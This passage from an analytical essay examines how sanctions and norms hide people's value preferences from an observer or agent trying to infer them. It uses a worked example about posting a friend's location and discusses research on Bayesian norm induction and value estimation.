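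The Ultimatum Game would be a good second game, because the threat of rejection works like a sanction for low offers. Someone who offers half in the Ultimatum Game may value equality or may fear rejection. If the same person also gives half in the Dictator Game, fear of rejection cannot be the reason for that choice, though they may still want to look fair to the experimenter.

### What a sanction hides

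Frank's case shows how much information a sanction can remove. Let *x* be the weight that Frank gives to his own pleasure, and 1 − *x* the weight that he gives to Harold's privacy, so that *x* above 0.5 means he prefers pleasure. Posting publicly violates Harold's prohibition. Suppose that it gains one unit of pleasure and loses one unit of privacy. Frank's overall gain from violating the norm is

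*d* = *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1.

If *s* is the sanction Frank expects, measured on the same scale, he complies when *d* is at most *s*, or equivalently when *x* is at most (1 + *s*)/2. The last column of the table assumes that every weight from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the observer saw what he did.

| Sanction *s* | What compliance shows | What violation shows | Chance that a compliant Frank prefers privacy |
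|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *x* ≤ 0.5 | *x* > 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.2 | *x* ≤ 0.6 | *x* > 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.6 | *x* ≤ 0.8 | *x* > 0.8 | 63% |
| 1 | nothing | (Frank never violates) | 50% |

Without a sanction, an observer can infer Frank's value ordering from his silence. With a sanction of 0.6, Frank might stay silent even though pleasure matters four times as much to him as Harold's privacy. With a sanction of 1, everyone complies, so the observer learns nothing from his silence.

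Violations are more informative than compliance. If Frank posts despite a sanction, he must prefer pleasure, and the heavier the sanction, the stronger his preference must be. Compliance reveals his ordering only when there is no sanction. But compliance becomes more informative than violation if other people reward the violation. If Frank's friends would admire him for posting, and their admiration is worth 0.6 to him, then *s* is −0.6. If he still stays silent, *x* is at most 0.2.

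These conclusions assume that the gain and the loss are equal. If the post would reduce Harold's privacy by two units, Frank complies without any sanction whenever *x* is at most 2/3. His decision not to post then no longer shows which value he prefers, for the same reason that the driver on the highway may care more about efficiency.

The observer also has to know how likely Frank thinks the penalty is. A penalty of 1 that he thinks is 60% likely amounts to a sanction of 0.6. If the observer knows only that Frank puts the chance somewhere between 20% and 80%, compliance shows that *x* is at most 0.9, and violation shows that it is more than 0.6.

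Argumentation has the same problem. Suppose Frank has another argument against posting, based on the value of harmony, which is that Harold would be angry. If the observer's diagram omits this argument, an observer using a method such as FIND AUDIENCE will conclude that Frank did not post because he prefers privacy to pleasure, when he may only prefer harmony to pleasure. An Elessar agent includes expected sanctions in its utilities, so its actions would mislead an observer in the same way.

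### Varying the sanction

One remedy is to observe the same person under different sanctions. If Frank stays silent when the sanction is 0.6 but posts when it is 0.2, then *x* lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Observing Frank at a sanction of 0.4 would halve that range.

The Hadza, whose offers in the Ultimatum Game Atkinson and Bench-Capon modelled, are an example. An observer who saw only the equal splits in the large camp might have concluded that its members believed strongly in equality. But offers were lower in the small camp, where rejection was rarer. If people in the two camps have similar values, this suggests that the risk of rejection was a major reason for the equal splits.

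Varying the sanction also helps with people who do not always choose what is best for them. Liscio and colleagues' 2023 paper repeats a known criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, that it is not feasible to estimate a person's rationality and their value preferences at the same time. A common way to model imperfect choice gives the chance that Frank posts as

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(*d* − *s*)</sup>),

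where a higher *β* means that he picks the better option more reliably. Suppose the sanction is 0.6 and Frank posts 27% of the time. He might be fairly erratic and nearly indifferent between the two values (*β* = 2, *x* = 0.55), or much more consistent and strongly in favour of pleasure (*β* = 10, *x* = 0.75). Both pairs of numbers predict the same 27%. If the sanction disappears, the first Frank posts 55% of the time and the second 99% of the time, so the observer can tell them apart.

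This method cannot separate a person's values from their respect for norms as such. Suppose that breaking a prohibition bothers Frank by an amount *c* even when nobody finds out. He now complies when *d* is at most *s* + *c*. If he switches between posting and silence at a sanction of 0.4, then *x* equals 0.7 + *c*/2. That could be 0.7 if *c* is zero, or 0.9 if *c* is 0.4. Changing the sanction again would not show which is right. The observer would have to see similar choices that no norm governs, such as whether Frank posts when he is with a friend who has never objected.

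In practice, an app should not threaten its users with different penalties to see how they respond, so it would have to wait for sanctions to vary on their own. When they do, the context usually changes too. For example, Harold may be less likely to see a post from a hospital than one from Times Square, but Frank may also care more about privacy in a hospital. If Frank then stays silent, the observer cannot assume that his weights are the same as before.

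### Asking for the reason

Frank could tell his agent why he did not post. "Harold hates being seen online" suggests concern for privacy, while "Harold would be furious" suggests fear of a sanction. The energy survey suggests that such explanations contain information that choices lack. But its participants faced no penalty for supporting one policy over another, so the study does not show that stated reasons can distinguish the influence of values from that of norms. Stated reasons may be least reliable when the observer most needs them to make this distinction, because someone who complies out of fear has a motive to claim they acted on principle.

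Liscio and colleagues recommend asking people about an actual choice, such as why they voted for a particular proposal, instead of which values they prefer in general. This limits what an agent can ask about norms. For example, whether Frank would post if Harold could never find out is the kind of hypothetical question they distrust. The agent could instead wait until Harold has gone home and ask Frank about what he does then.

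Their 2023 paper also describes how an agent might follow up a doubtful estimate. Amber takes part in an online debate about pandemic rules, and her estimated value ranking differs sharply from society's. Her agent considers whether it misread her behaviour, whether the list of values omits something she cares about, and whether she disagrees that her ranking differs from society's. It then shows her which values it found in her contributions and asks her to explain a particular vote. When norms also shape behaviour, another possibility to check is that Amber voted as she did because others were watching.

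### Inferring norms and values together

So far, the observer has known which norms apply, but a newcomer has to infer those as well. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that infer norms by looking for apparent violations of self-interest. If an agent that wants apples keeps walking past a tree full of them, there may be a rule against picking those apples. The learner calculates how likely each observed action would be if a given norm existed, and updates its belief in that norm by Bayes' rule. It assumes that everyone shares the same norms while pursuing their own desires, so it can combine evidence from the whole population.

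That assumption could help with values too. Suppose an observer assigns a 50% chance to a norm against posting existing, and a 50% chance to any given person preferring privacy to pleasure. If the norm exists, everyone obeys it and stays silent. Otherwise, only people who prefer privacy stay silent. The table shows what the observer should believe after seeing that Frank, and perhaps others, are silent.

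| People observed, all silent | Chance that the norm exists | Chance that Frank prefers privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Frank alone | 67% | 67% |
| Frank and two others | 89% | 56% |
| Frank and nine others | 99.9% | 50% |

The more people stay silent, the less an observer can learn about Frank from his silence, because the norm explains it. In this simple model, if one of the others posts, the observer can rule out the norm and conclude from Frank's silence that he prefers privacy. A realistic model would allow for occasional violations, so one post would weaken the case for a norm without refuting it.

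The calculation treats people's values as independent of each other. But in a community where nearly everyone cares about privacy, ten people might stay silent without any norm, and the observer would wrongly infer one. Mistakes of this kind occur in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, where simulated agents gather apples and keep a river clean, and a newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps. Up to five of 68 possible norms are in force.

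| Norms in force | Share of real norms that the newcomer found | Share of the norms it believed in that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

The newcomer quickly found most of the norms but also inferred many that did not exist. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The river never became that dirty, because the agents responsible for cleaning it kept doing so. Some of the other false norms overlapped with real ones, for example by having the same rule with a different threshold.

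The newcomer also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but to do so a farmer first had to catch up with a cleaner. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4.

An observer who believes in a norm that does not exist will dismiss evidence about people's values, and one who misses a real norm will mistake compliance for a value preference. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan infer norms but not values, since their newcomer starts with a model of what the other agents want. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate value weights but need to know the effects of any norms in advance. A combined method would have to learn norms and values together from behaviour that depends on both. To tell them apart, it would need people who differ in their values or situations that differ in their norms.

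Sanctions could supply some of the missing evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left them out of their experiments and instead gave the agents a built-in reluctance to break norms, equivalent to *c* in Frank's case. They point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. If Harold quarrels with someone who has posted his location, an observer learns that the prohibition exists and that Harold thought his privacy worth a quarrel. The inference about Harold's values is weaker where people must punish violators to avoid punishment themselves, as in the simulations that Bench-Capon and Modgil cite.

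A norm need not serve any value. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started a group with no norms, its members came to agree on several by watching and imitating one another, and many of these norms had no useful function. An observer who inferred a value from each norm would attribute values to the group that none of its members holds.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* counts Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method among those that risk spreading unjust norms. Value inference can make this worse. If an organisation punishes violations heavily, nearly everyone complies, and their compliance reflects the strength of the sanctions rather than their values. If the organisation treats that compliance as support when trying to bring norms and values into equilibrium, it will conclude that the norm fits its members' values and keep both the norm and the penalty.
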